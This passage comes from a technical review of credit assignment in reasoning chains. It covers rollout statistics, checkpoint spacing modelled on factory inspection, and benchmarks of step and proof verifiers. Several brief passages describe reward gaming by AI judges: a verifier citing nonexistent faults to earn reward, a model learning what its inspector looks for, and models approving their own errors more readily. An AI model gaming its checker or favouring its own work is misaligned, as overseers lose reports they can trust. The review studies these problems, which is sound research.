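independent ones would, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. On grade-school problems, Emadi measured a ρ of about 0.49 and found that 16 rollouts were worth 2.2 independent ones. (The ceiling for ρ = 0.49 is 2.0, so the measurement slightly exceeds it.)

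The formula is correct, but ρ is zero for independent samples from one fixed prefix, because each rollout is a new draw from the same distribution. Emadi assumes this independence when deriving the basic variance of a rollout average, but then assumes a positive correlation between the same rollouts in the theorem about the cap.

The causes Emadi lists for the correlation do not create it at a fixed prefix. One is an error in the shared prefix, which lowers every rollout's chance of success. That chance is the prefix's value, which the rollouts are supposed to measure. Another is a model that writes almost the same continuation every time. Its chance of success from that prefix is then close to 0 or 1, and a few rollouts are enough to show which.

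Correlation appears when the starting point varies. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a test 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. If it solves a randomly chosen question once, the question is probably an easy one, so a second attempt will probably succeed too. Here ρ is the variance of the success rates across questions divided by the variance of a single result, or 0.35²/0.25 = 0.49. That matches Emadi's measurement, even though every attempt at a given question is independent.

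The next table shows the standard error of two estimates that use rollouts from a single question, chosen at random for the second estimate.

| Rollouts | Success rate on that question (85%) | Average success rate over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 1,600 | 0.009 | 0.35 |

The cap of 1/ρ therefore applies to estimates of an average over questions or prefixes, and improving such an estimate requires more questions. It also applies to Emadi's test of whether step *t* leaves chains on track 66% or 50% of the time, because all the rollouts from one prefix give information about only one of the states that the step can lead to. The cap does not apply to estimates of a given prefix's value, so it does not limit rollout labels or VinePPO's advantages. It also does not apply to GRPO's group average, because that average estimates the success rate on one question.

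Emadi does not explain how ρ was calculated. The experiment used several rollouts per question, and independent attempts at a single question could not have produced a ρ of 0.49, so the value probably comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

The distinction affects how far sampling can extend the critical horizon. With ρ = 0.49 and η = 0.9, Emadi's formula implies that unlimited rollouts from each starting point would extend it by less than seven steps. Without the cap, 1,000 rollouts extend it by 66 steps, or by 19 if η = 0.7. Sampling is less limited than Emadi suggests, although each further step still multiplies the number of rollouts needed.

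### Learning from final answers which step is wrong

Values describe a step's contribution, but a model can also learn from outcomes to estimate whether the step is valid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) starts from the principle that a chain is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Its process reward model reads a chain once and gives every prefix *t* a probability *p*_*t* of containing an error. A formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the chain, and the model is trained to make that prediction match the final result.

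The simplest formula takes the highest probability. In preliminary tests, this made the model assess only the last prefix, which contains the whole chain and is enough to predict the result, and give every earlier prefix the same meaningless score. The method therefore uses a weighted average, *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, in which each weight *w*_*t* is proportional to exp(*p*_*t*/α). Suspicious prefixes get the most weight, but every prefix gets some. If the probabilities for the five pencil steps were 0.05, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined prediction with α = 0.2 would be 0.90, whereas a plain average would give 0.73.

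The model must give a low score to every prefix of a chain with a right answer, and a high score to at least one prefix of each chain with a wrong answer. It can locate an error under these rules because sound prefixes also occur in chains with right answers, where they must score low.

The paper proves that, for a small enough α, minimising the expected error recovers the correct label of every prefix. The theorem assumes that sound prefixes do not appear too much more often in wrong chains than in right ones. For a sound prefix of value *V*, the ratio of wrong to right chains is (1 − *V*)/*V*. This is 0.25 for the pencil problem's first step, but about 23,000 for a sound prefix with 1,000 steps left in the brittle chain. A higher ratio requires a smaller α, which puts nearly all the weight on one prefix, so the model learns little from the others. The theorem also does not establish how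 many chains the model needs.

The main analysis leaves out self-correction, which an appendix handles by transforming the chain. Right answers that follow uncorrected errors would still give the model false labels. In experiments with 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the method used the chains from the Math-Shepherd dataset but not their rollout labels. The paper reports that the method was better than earlier outcome-trained models at finding errors and choosing among several solutions.

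*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write out its analysis of a finished solution, then label each step and give a verdict on the whole solution. The model earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote. No one grades the step labels, but they can still improve because the model is more likely to reach the right verdict if it finds errors such as 8 × 15 = 110 in its analysis.

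Fan and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models on 3,200 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score balances accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Model | Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K data | People | 56.5 |
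| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 final results | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AutoPSV | 197,000 final results | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues' method | 3,200 final results | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Fan and colleagues' method | 3,200 final results | 85.2 |

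The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 62.5 on grade-school problems but 7.7 on the hardest set, while the one trained on human labels fell from 68.2 to 44.3. The larger drop is consistent with rollout labels being poor where the model rarely reaches the right answer. SCAN, a rollout-based method that also started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did no better than asking the untrained model to find the error.

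Fan and colleagues support their method with a lower limit on the information that the written analysis contains about the correctness of the steps. It is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all step labels are known)

If the outcome is completely uncertain beforehand (1 bit), 10% of verdicts are wrong (0.47 bits) and the last term is 0.1 bits, the analysis must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. But the outcome is only "right" or "wrong", so this lower bound can never exceed 1 bit. One bit is enough to show that there is an error somewhere, but identifying the first error among 16 steps can take 4 bits. The theory therefore does not explain why the models became so good at locating errors. The models could already locate many errors before training, and rewarding correct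 verdicts probably taught them to use this ability more reliably.

A step's distance from the answer has little effect on the method, because the model reads the step and applies its own knowledge of arithmetic. The method does depend on whether checking the steps is the best way to reach the verdict. Fan and colleagues expect weaker results if a model can predict the outcome without an analysis, or if the steps only loosely determine success. On tasks in which AI agents search for information or use software tools, accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% for the "Thinking" model and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the "Instruct" model.

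## Where to place checks: the parallel with inspection in production

When a product fails its final test after many production stages, the manufacturer may not know which stage was at fault. It can add inspection stations along the line, but each one costs money, so it has to decide how many to build and where. Emadi poses the same question for reasoning chains, asking where a checker should examine the chain if final answers reveal too little about the early steps.

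### Inspection planning in factories

Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) opened this field of research. It shows how to choose where to inspect, and how much to inspect at each point, to minimize the total cost of inspection and scrap. The plan must either keep finished products at a set quality level or include a cost for the defects that get through. The cheapest plan always lies at an extreme point of the set of possible plans, so far fewer plans need to be compared. Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest plan for the whole line by building it from the best plans for parts of the line.

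Suppose a production line has ten stages, and each adds $10 of work and spoils 2% of the items. After five stages, 9.6% of the items are spoiled. Scrapping them there saves $50 of further work on each, or an average of $4.80 per item inspected. An inspection that costs less than this pays for itself, even if the final test would have caught every bad item.

A later paper, *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), by Eppen and Hurst, allows for inspectors who make mistakes. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing* (2006), by Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, continues from Raz's 1986 survey. Most of the 58 papers it classifies weigh the cost of inspection against the cost of repairing or scrapping defective items and of letting defects reach customers.

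Planning of this kind catches bad items but, as Mandroli and colleagues point out, does not improve the process that makes them. They describe a second, largely separate branch of research in which engineers place sensors to find out which part of the process causes the defects. This branch is the closer parallel to credit assignment.

Emadi draws a contrast with the first branch, which implicitly assumes that a defect leaves a lasting trace, so that enough final tests would reveal the quality of any stage. Signal decay is another reason to inspect, because if the trace fades, an intermediate check may be the only practical way to learn anything about an early stage.

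Engineers in the second branch already knew that evidence can disappear along the production line. In *Optimal Sensor Distribution for Variation Diagnosis in Multistation Assembly Processes*, Ding, Kim and colleagues (2003) analysed a process in which Station I joins two parts, Station II adds two more, and Station III inspects the result. Fixtures hold the parts in position, and a faulty fixture makes the positions vary. Engineers measure the parts to trace this variation to its sources. A diagnosability index is the number of independent equations the measurements supply, divided by the number of unknown sources.

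With one sensor on each of the four parts at Station III, the index was 0.889. Adding more sensors at Station II or III did not raise it, but adding one at Station I raised it to 1. These five sensors were as effective as the 20 needed to measure every part fully at every station.

In Ding and colleagues' model, information about a fixture can be lost when the joined parts move to the next station. Whatever survives that move survives all the later ones, so the loss doesn't grow further down the line. Engineers therefore need a check where the information is lost, and checks at regular intervals would be wasteful. Emadi's theory allows for such sudden losses, but its simplest and best-known result assumes a steady loss.

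### From stages to steps

Emadi matches the parts of the two problems as follows.

| Production line | Reasoning chain |
|---|---|
| Stage | Step |
| Detailed condition of the product | Full text of the prefix |
| Quality grade | Abstract state, or what the chain has established |
| Rework | Self-correction |
| Inspection station | Checkpoint, where a checker reports on the state reached |
| Final test | Grading of the answer |

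Rework on a production line weakens the evidence about earlier stages, just as self-correction does in a reasoning chain. In one of Emadi's examples, a polishing stage turns 55% of marginal items and 20% of defective ones into good items, while 85% of good items stay good. The outcome distributions for good and defective items overlap by 0.35, so at most 65% of the divergence between two hypotheses about an earlier stage remains after polishing (η ≤ 0.65).

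A checkpoint after step *u* shortens the distance that the evidence about step *t* has to travel from *H* − *t* to *u* − *t*. The minimum number of chains becomes

*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(*u* − *t*) · Δ²)

In a 100-step chain with η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a total error of 0.1, judging step 10 from final answers takes at least 106,000 chains. A checkpoint after step 30 lowers the minimum to 67.

If the checker judges step *t* itself, as the human labellers of Lightman and colleagues did, there is no distance between the step and the check. Emadi treats such labels as inspections that bring nearby steps within reach, but when every step has its own label, there is no spacing problem to solve. Spacing matters if labelling every step is too expensive, or if the checker can assess only the state reached. For example, running the tests on a half-finished program can show that it is broken without showing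 which edit broke it.

Checks on prefixes can also locate the first error in a single chain, without any statistics. If the first 100 steps are sound but the first 200 contain an error, the first error is between steps 101 and 200. A reliable checker that can judge any prefix could find the first error in a faulty 1,000-step chain with ten checks, by halving the range each time as OmegaPRM does with rollouts. Nine equally spaced checks would only narrow it down to 100 steps. Emadi's schedules are fixed in advance, so they cannot use the result of one check to decide where to place the next.

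### How many checkpoints, and where

With a fixed schedule and a constant η, the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap between checkpoints. If *m* checkpoints divide *H* steps into *m* + 1 segments, at least one segment has *H*/(*m* + 1) steps or more. Emadi concludes that equal spacing best protects against the worst case because it minimizes the longest gap.

To keep every step within the critical horizon *H*_crit, the number of checkpoints must be at least

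*m* ≥ ⌈*H*/*H*_crit⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next table applies this to a 1,000-step chain with a million sampled chains and Δ² = 0.1, using the approximate horizon ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η).

| | η = 0.9 | η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical horizon, in steps | about 109 | about 32 |
| Minimum number of checkpoints from the formula | 9 | 30 |
| Longest gap with that number | 100 | 33 |
| Checkpoints that bring every gap within the horizon | 9 | 31 |
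| Checkpoints actually needed in a two-state chain for a total error of 0.1 | 11 | 39 |

At η = 0.7, the formula's minimum of 30 checkpoints is too few because of rounding. Thirty checkpoints create 31 segments, and 1,000 steps do not divide evenly into 31, so some segments have 33 steps. Emadi acknowledges that one more checkpoint may be necessary for this reason. The shortfall also depends on how Emadi measures distance, which is from each step to the next checkpoint strictly after it. If a checkpoint placed right after a step also counted for that step, the greatest distance would be 32 steps and 30 checkpoints would be enough.

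A more serious gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that the horizon can rule out a schedule but cannot guarantee that one works. Emadi nevertheless states that the condition for a segment is also sufficient, but the proof uses only the lower limit on the number of chains. In the two-state chain, 66% are on track after a sound step and 50% after a flawed one. At η = 0.9, these shares differ by only 0.08 percentage points after 100 steps. Even the best test on a million reports then has a total error of 0.41, although the schedule with nine checkpoints meets Emadi's condition. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 11 checkpoints. In other chains, the signal can fade faster than the minimum rate set by η, which would require even more checkpoints.

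Longer chains need more checkpoints. With a fixed number of sampled chains, the permitted gap stays the same, so the number of checkpoints grows in proportion to *H*. If the number of sampled chains grows as a power of *H*, the permitted gap grows with log *H*, and the number of checkpoints must grow at least as fast as *H*/log *H*. For example, with η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and *H*² sampled chains, the formula requires at least 9 checkpoints for 1,000 steps, 65 for 10,000 and 508 for 100,000.

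These minimums apply to an observer who uses only the checkers' reports. A learner that can recognise intermediate states and pool data across chains may need fewer checkpoints, or none, just as it can learn from final answers beyond the critical horizon.

### Uneven loss and the cost of checking

When η varies from step to step, counting steps no longer works, so Emadi replaces the count with an information distance, to which each step adds its own ln(1/η). A step that preserves 95% of the divergence adds 0.05, and one that preserves 60% adds 0.51. A segment is permissible if its total does not exceed ln(*n*Δ²/(1 − ε)²). A greedy procedure starts at the beginning of the chain and places each checkpoint as late as this limit allows. No other permissible schedule uses fewer checkpoints, because the same number of checkpoints cannot cover more of the chain.

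In Emadi's example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company. η is 0.6 for the first 11 contacts and 0.95 for the rest. With 1,000 customers, Δ² = 0.3 and a total error of 0.1, the limit is 5.91. The first 16 contacts add up to 5.88, so the greedy procedure places its only checkpoint at the 16th contact.

This checkpoint comes five contacts after the strong loss has ended, although Emadi describes it as lying where the loss is strongest. The procedure minimises the number of checkpoints and leaves the first contact almost as hard to judge as the limit allows. A single checkpoint after contact 7 would split the total loss more evenly and reduce the minimum number of customers from about 960 to 154. For a given number of checkpoints, equalising the information distance between them is therefore better than placing each as late as possible.

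The same applies to the choice of how many checkpoints to use. In Emadi's semiconductor example, a wafer goes through 50 stages with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. The final test costs $10 per wafer and each intermediate inspection $50. Emadi recommends the smallest number of inspections that brings every stage within the horizon for 10,000 wafers, which is one, and expects negligible savings in sample size from any more. Emadi's own formula gives a different answer:

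| Intermediate inspections | Longest gap | Minimum number of wafers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 13,700 | $137,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 236 | $14,200 |
| 2 | 17 | 65 | $7,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | $4,400 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 | $4,600 |

By this measure, four inspections are the cheapest option. The wafer counts are minimums, and a real study would need more, but the table shows how quickly shorter gaps between inspections reduce the required sample, until the cost of inspecting outweighs the savings. For reasoning chains, the best number of checks depends on the checker. A program can compare final answers almost for free, while an expert who reads a long proof might cost thousands of times as much, which favours fewer checkpoints.

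Emadi also tested equal spacing numerically, with 20 steps, η = 0.9 and three checkpoints. The worst-case error was 0.41 for equal spacing, 0.77 when all the checkpoints were near the start or end, and 0.69 for a random schedule. These figures equal 1 − 0.9^*L*, where *L* is the longest gap (5, 14 and 11 steps). They therefore follow directly from the formula for the share of the divergence that disappears, and are not evidence that equal spacing helps find errors in practice.

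### When the checker makes mistakes

Emadi treats a checker's noisy report as one more lossy step at the end of a segment. Suppose a checker reports "on track" or "off track" and is wrong at random with probability *q* in either direction. This acts like one step of the two-state chain, so the report preserves at most (1 − 2*q*)² of the divergence. It shortens the reach by ln(1/(1 − 2*q*)²) / ln(1/η) steps.

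| Error rate of the checker | Divergence preserved | Reach lost, η = 0.9 | Reach lost, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 4 steps | 1 step |
| 30% | 16% | 17 steps | 5 steps |

If every gap in the 1,000-step chain has to fit within the shorter reach, a 30% error rate raises the number of checkpoints only from 9 to 10 at η = 0.9 and from 31 to 37 at η = 0.7. Even a poor checker seems almost as good as a perfect one, because noise in its report reduces the signal only once, while the loss from the steps accumulates over the whole segment. One-sided mistakes have even less effect. A checker that misses 10% of errors but never raises a false alarm shortens the reach by about one step at η = 0.9.

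This tolerance depends on the checker's mistakes being random and on having enough chains for them to average out. If a checker always accepts a certain type of flawed argument, it gives the same report for the sound and the flawed state, and checking more chains won't reveal the difference. When someone uses ten checks to find the error in a single chain by halving, a checker that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time. The accuracy of checkers, and whether their mistakes are systematic, therefore matters more than these small losses of reach suggest.

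### Where the parallel breaks down

Unlike a factory, whose physical stages stay in the same order, a reasoning chain has no fixed divisions. *PDCR* (2026), which covers models that reason about images, lists three ways researchers divide chains into steps: training the model to write explicit markers such as "Step 1", cutting where the model's confidence in the next token changes, and, most commonly, applying simple rules to the text. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) criticises the lack of a principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends, so a process reward model may penalise a valid step merely because the cut came at an awkward point in the sentence.

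The choice of unit has little effect on the spacing formula. If a line has 20 tokens and preserves 90% of the divergence, each token preserves 99.5% on average. The critical horizon of 109 lines becomes 2,185 tokens, which is the same amount of text. A bigger problem is that η is unlikely to be constant, because a long passage of routine algebra and a single change of plan can each count as one step. The greedy procedure could handle a varying η if someone knew its value for each step. A manufacturer can estimate η from records of how often items move from one grade to another, but nobody has such records for the abstract states of a reasoning chain.

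Some steps also make sense only in light of later ones. A proof by contradiction begins by assuming something false, and a checker that looked only at that line might reject it. Emadi compares this problem to a component that a factory can test only after assembly. In such cases, Emadi writes, validity belongs to the whole sequence and a final check is necessary. But then the proposed remedy for a fading signal is unavailable, however long the chain. A practical compromise would be to check each self-contained part of the argument, such as a lemma or a subroutine, once it is complete. The checkpoints would then follow the structure of the argument and might be very unevenly spaced.

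Backtracking causes a related problem because a reasoning model may abandon an approach at any time, whereas factories decide when to send items back for rework. A checkpoint in the middle of an abandoned attempt would catch an error that has no effect on the answer. If the model then starts again from the question, chains with good and bad first attempts end up in much the same state, and nearly all the evidence about the first attempt disappears at once. This resembles the sudden loss in Ding and colleagues' assembly line more than a steady decay. A check on the first attempt would work best just before the model abandons it, but a schedule fixed in advance can't guarantee that timing.

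Training also changes the process being inspected, whereas Emadi's analysis assumes that one fixed model wrote all the chains. Kim and colleagues found that training a model to recover from its mistakes made good and bad openings harder to tell apart, which is consistent with a falling η. If η fell from 0.9 to 0.7 during training, the minimum number of checkpoints for the 1,000-step chain would rise from 9 to 31. A developer would then have to keep estimating η and revising the schedule, or use more checkpoints than necessary from the start. Unlike a wafer, a model rewarded at checkpoints can also learn what the inspector looks for.

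### Evidence on spacing

Much of the research on how often to check concerns the search for an answer, not training. A model proposes possible next steps, and a verifier selects which to keep. This resembles factory screening more closely than credit assignment does, because the aim is to discard bad partial solutions before using more compute on them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes how large a block to verify at a time as a recurring question in this research.

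*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates the benefit of frequent checks with a monkey that types at random while a perfect verifier checks the text every *g* characters. Suppose the keyboard has 27 keys and the target is the 18 characters of "to be or not to be". If the verifier checks every character and the monkey retypes the wrong ones, the phrase takes 486 keystrokes on average. Checking every two characters raises this to about 13,000, and every three to about 354,000. The expected number of keystrokes grows exponentially with the gap between checks but only in proportion to the length of the text, much as in Emadi's theory.

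A language model is far better than random typing at producing the next few words, so it can go much longer between checks. The paper argues that checking after every conventional step may not be the best choice, since some models are wordier than others and the amount of text in a coherent thought varies between tasks. It therefore makes the interval an adjustable setting. At one extreme, the model writes several complete solutions, and the verifier checks them only at the end and picks the best.

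Frequent checks also leave less of the budget for writing solutions. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses this trade-off as

*N* = *C* / (*C*_gen + *c*₀ + *c*₁*g*)

where *N* is the number of solutions that a budget *C* can pay for, *C*_gen is the cost of writing one, and *c*₀ + *c*₁*g* is the cost of checking it. Here *g* runs from 0 (checking only the complete solution) to 1 (checking every step). Suppose writing a solution costs 1 unit, checking the whole costs 0.1 and checking every step adds 0.9. A budget of 100 then pays for 90 solutions with a final check or 50 with full checking. Full checking is worthwhile only if the verifier becomes accurate enough to make up for the 40 missing solutions. The model assumes that finer checking never makes the verifier less accurate, which is doubtful if awkward cuts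 cause it to reject valid steps.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates an advantage during training for each segment of a chain, instead of for each token or the whole chain. A segment ends either after a fixed number of tokens or after a fixed number of tokens to which the model gave a low probability. A low probability suggests that the model could easily have written something else, so the chance of success is more likely to change there. In a variant of the method, only these low-probability tokens receive the segment's advantage.

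This second rule resembles spacing checkpoints by information distance, since it sets more boundaries where more is likely to happen. With these adaptive boundaries, the method was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO on grade-school problems. For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues arranged the rollouts in a tree to reduce computation. This version beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on competition problems with limits of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

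These gains show that assigning credit to segments can work better than giving the whole chain a single score. Segments help here because there are fewer values to estimate than with single tokens, so the same number of rollouts gives a more accurate estimate of each. The gains do not show that checkpoints restore a faded signal, because the values still come from rollouts to the final answer.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a test of step feedback with different boundaries. It split chains at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit markers, and rewarded the steps using another language model's judgement, a comparison of intermediate values with the correct ones, or a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of the attempts provided a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. The paper attributes the failure to the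 rewards, which were hard to design and differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference. If that is right, moving the boundaries could not have helped, because the rewards would have given too little information at any of them.

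## Checkers that judge the step itself

When a checker judges the step itself, the step's distance from the answer doesn't weaken the evidence. The reliability of that evidence depends on which errors the checker misses and which valid steps it rejects. During training, models and programs do this checking in place of people.

### Classifiers and written verdicts

Many process reward models are classifiers. Most of these follow the design in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which gives each prefix of the chain a probability of containing an error. A small added layer computes this probability from the language model's internal state at the break after each step. The first step at which the probability passes a threshold, such as 50%, counts as the first error. The classifier generates no text, so checking a chain takes little more compute than processing it once.

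Good classifiers still depend on labelled steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several ways of training classifiers, and the one trained on a large additional set of step labels was best at finding errors.

A generative judge is an ordinary language model that receives the same text with an instruction to look for mistakes. It writes an analysis before its verdict, which takes far more compute, but the extra reasoning helps. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) let judges write up to 32,000 tokens. When they raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its F1 score for judging single steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6.

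### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, the usual test, contains various models' solutions to problems from four collections of increasing difficulty, as Gadetsky and colleagues describe. Because its F1 score is a harmonic mean, a judge that accepts everything scores zero. Small models now do well on it. For example, Fan and colleagues' best judge scored 85.2.

Pandit and colleagues built a harder test from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a result without enough justification. Judges either named the first wrong step or labelled every step, which also identifies the first wrong one.

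| Judge | F1, naming the first error | F1, labelling every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (classifier) | 37.3 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

The classifier in this table had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama 3.3 58.0. Weaker judges did badly because they accepted nearly every step, sound or not. Random guessing would locate the first error far less often than the 50 that Pandit and colleagues assume when they describe the classifier's result in the table as worse than random. With about nine steps per solution, a judge that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would score about 10.

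They also found that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judged their own steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps, and concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving. This standard is easy to meet, since a judge that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were.

### Longer chains

Nine steps is short for a reasoning model. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,236 chains that averaged about 4,400 tokens. Generative judges did clearly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Classifiers' scores changed less as length grew but were lower overall. The judges in this test, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the first DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best models, so the effect of length is more informative than the scores.

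Judging steps is difficult partly because false alarms accumulate over a long chain. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently, would get through 1,000 sound steps without a false alarm only about once in 23,000 attempts. A judge therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to find a first error that occurs late in a long chain. One false alarm can also cause others. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tested a method in which 44% of the false alarms were errors that had supposedly spread from an earlier step, often because the method had wrongly flagged one early statement.

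A judge may also overlook an error until its consequences appear. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that the first step a judge rejects may not be the one that introduced the error. An ideal judge would catch the error where it was introduced, because an error is by definition a step that is false or does not follow from the text before it. For fallible judges, they propose a method, PRO, which also checks whether each step is a sound basis for the next. If it is not, PRO examines the pair in smaller pieces, lists up to five possible sources of the error, and rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency disappears.

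On an addition task of adjustable size, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, a method that only checks forwards scored 99.4% on the smallest problems and 46.6% on the largest, while PRO scored 98.4% and 56.5%. With all four models tested on medical reasoning, PRO located more errors than the forward method but also rejected more sound chains. PRO can judge a step only after later steps have been written, but it does not require knowing whether the final answer is right.

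### Sound calculations in a wrong set-up

Suppose step 2 of the pencil chain read "The classes take 15 × 2 = 30 pencils". The multiplication is right, but the step uses the number of offices, 2, instead of the number of classes, 8. A judge that checks only the calculation will accept this step. He et al. found that most judges were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 score of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors.

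Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, produced such errors on purpose by changing one condition in a problem so that the method suited to the original question would still run smoothly but give a wrong answer. One question originally involved the distance Brian covers in seven days. The new version asked about one day, and the old method still gave 35. Small models attempted each problem four times, and when their answers disagreed, a judge examined one solution for each distinct answer. The judge had to quote from the question every fact that a solution relied on and mark whether the solution used it correctly.

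Using a stronger model as the judge raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote. When the small models judged their own solutions under the same instructions, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, because they approved their own reasoning about ten times as often as the stronger judge did. The required quotations did not help. The stronger judge did better by a further 0.6 to 9.2 points when it could reason freely.

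This comparison cannot show whether the stronger judge did better because it was more capable or because it had not made the errors itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the second effect. It gave six models the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for the model that had made it. At those odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

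### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a known result, so someone or something has to read the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that receives a problem and a proof and lists the faults it finds. It then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. During training, its reward for each score was

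1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade a sample of the verifier's analyses, and used the grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

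However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this kind of test circular and recommends evaluating with an unrelated judge or human labels.

To label new proofs without people, the verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. The proof received the lowest score given by any analysis, provided that the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. The final model, which writes, checks and revises its own proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded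 these proofs, so the result does not depend on the verifier's accuracy.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 888 university-level proofs written by models. The selection favoured proofs on which an automatic judge had given inconsistent verdicts, so the proofs in this set are harder to judge than typical ones.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
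|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Stronger models have appeared since this July 2026 test, so the best current judges may do better. The last column matters most for credit assignment, because a judge that rejects a proof for the wrong reason assigns the error to the wrong step.

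The first two columns show how strong the evidence from each verdict is. A judge's approval is stronger evidence the more likely the judge is to approve a valid proof than an invalid one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3.0 for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for Claude. For rejections, the ratio is the probability of rejecting an invalid proof divided by that of rejecting a valid one, which is 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 10.5 for Claude. If half of all proofs were invalid, a rejection by Claude would be right 91% of the time and an approval only 61% of the time. A lenient judge can therefore be useful for assigning blame even when its approvals are a poor basis for assigning credit.

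Agrawal and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to decide when a judge may overrule a majority vote. The weight of its approval has to exceed

(odds that the majority's answer is right) / (odds that the other answer is right)

Suppose answers with three of four votes are right 75% of the time (odds of 3) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). The approval then needs a weight of more than 12, far above either judge's weight on these proofs.

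Of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument, and 10% had errors of strategy. These shares depend partly on how common each type of error was, so they are not detection rates. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, the cause was almost always excessive strictness, often about conventional omissions or choices of notation.

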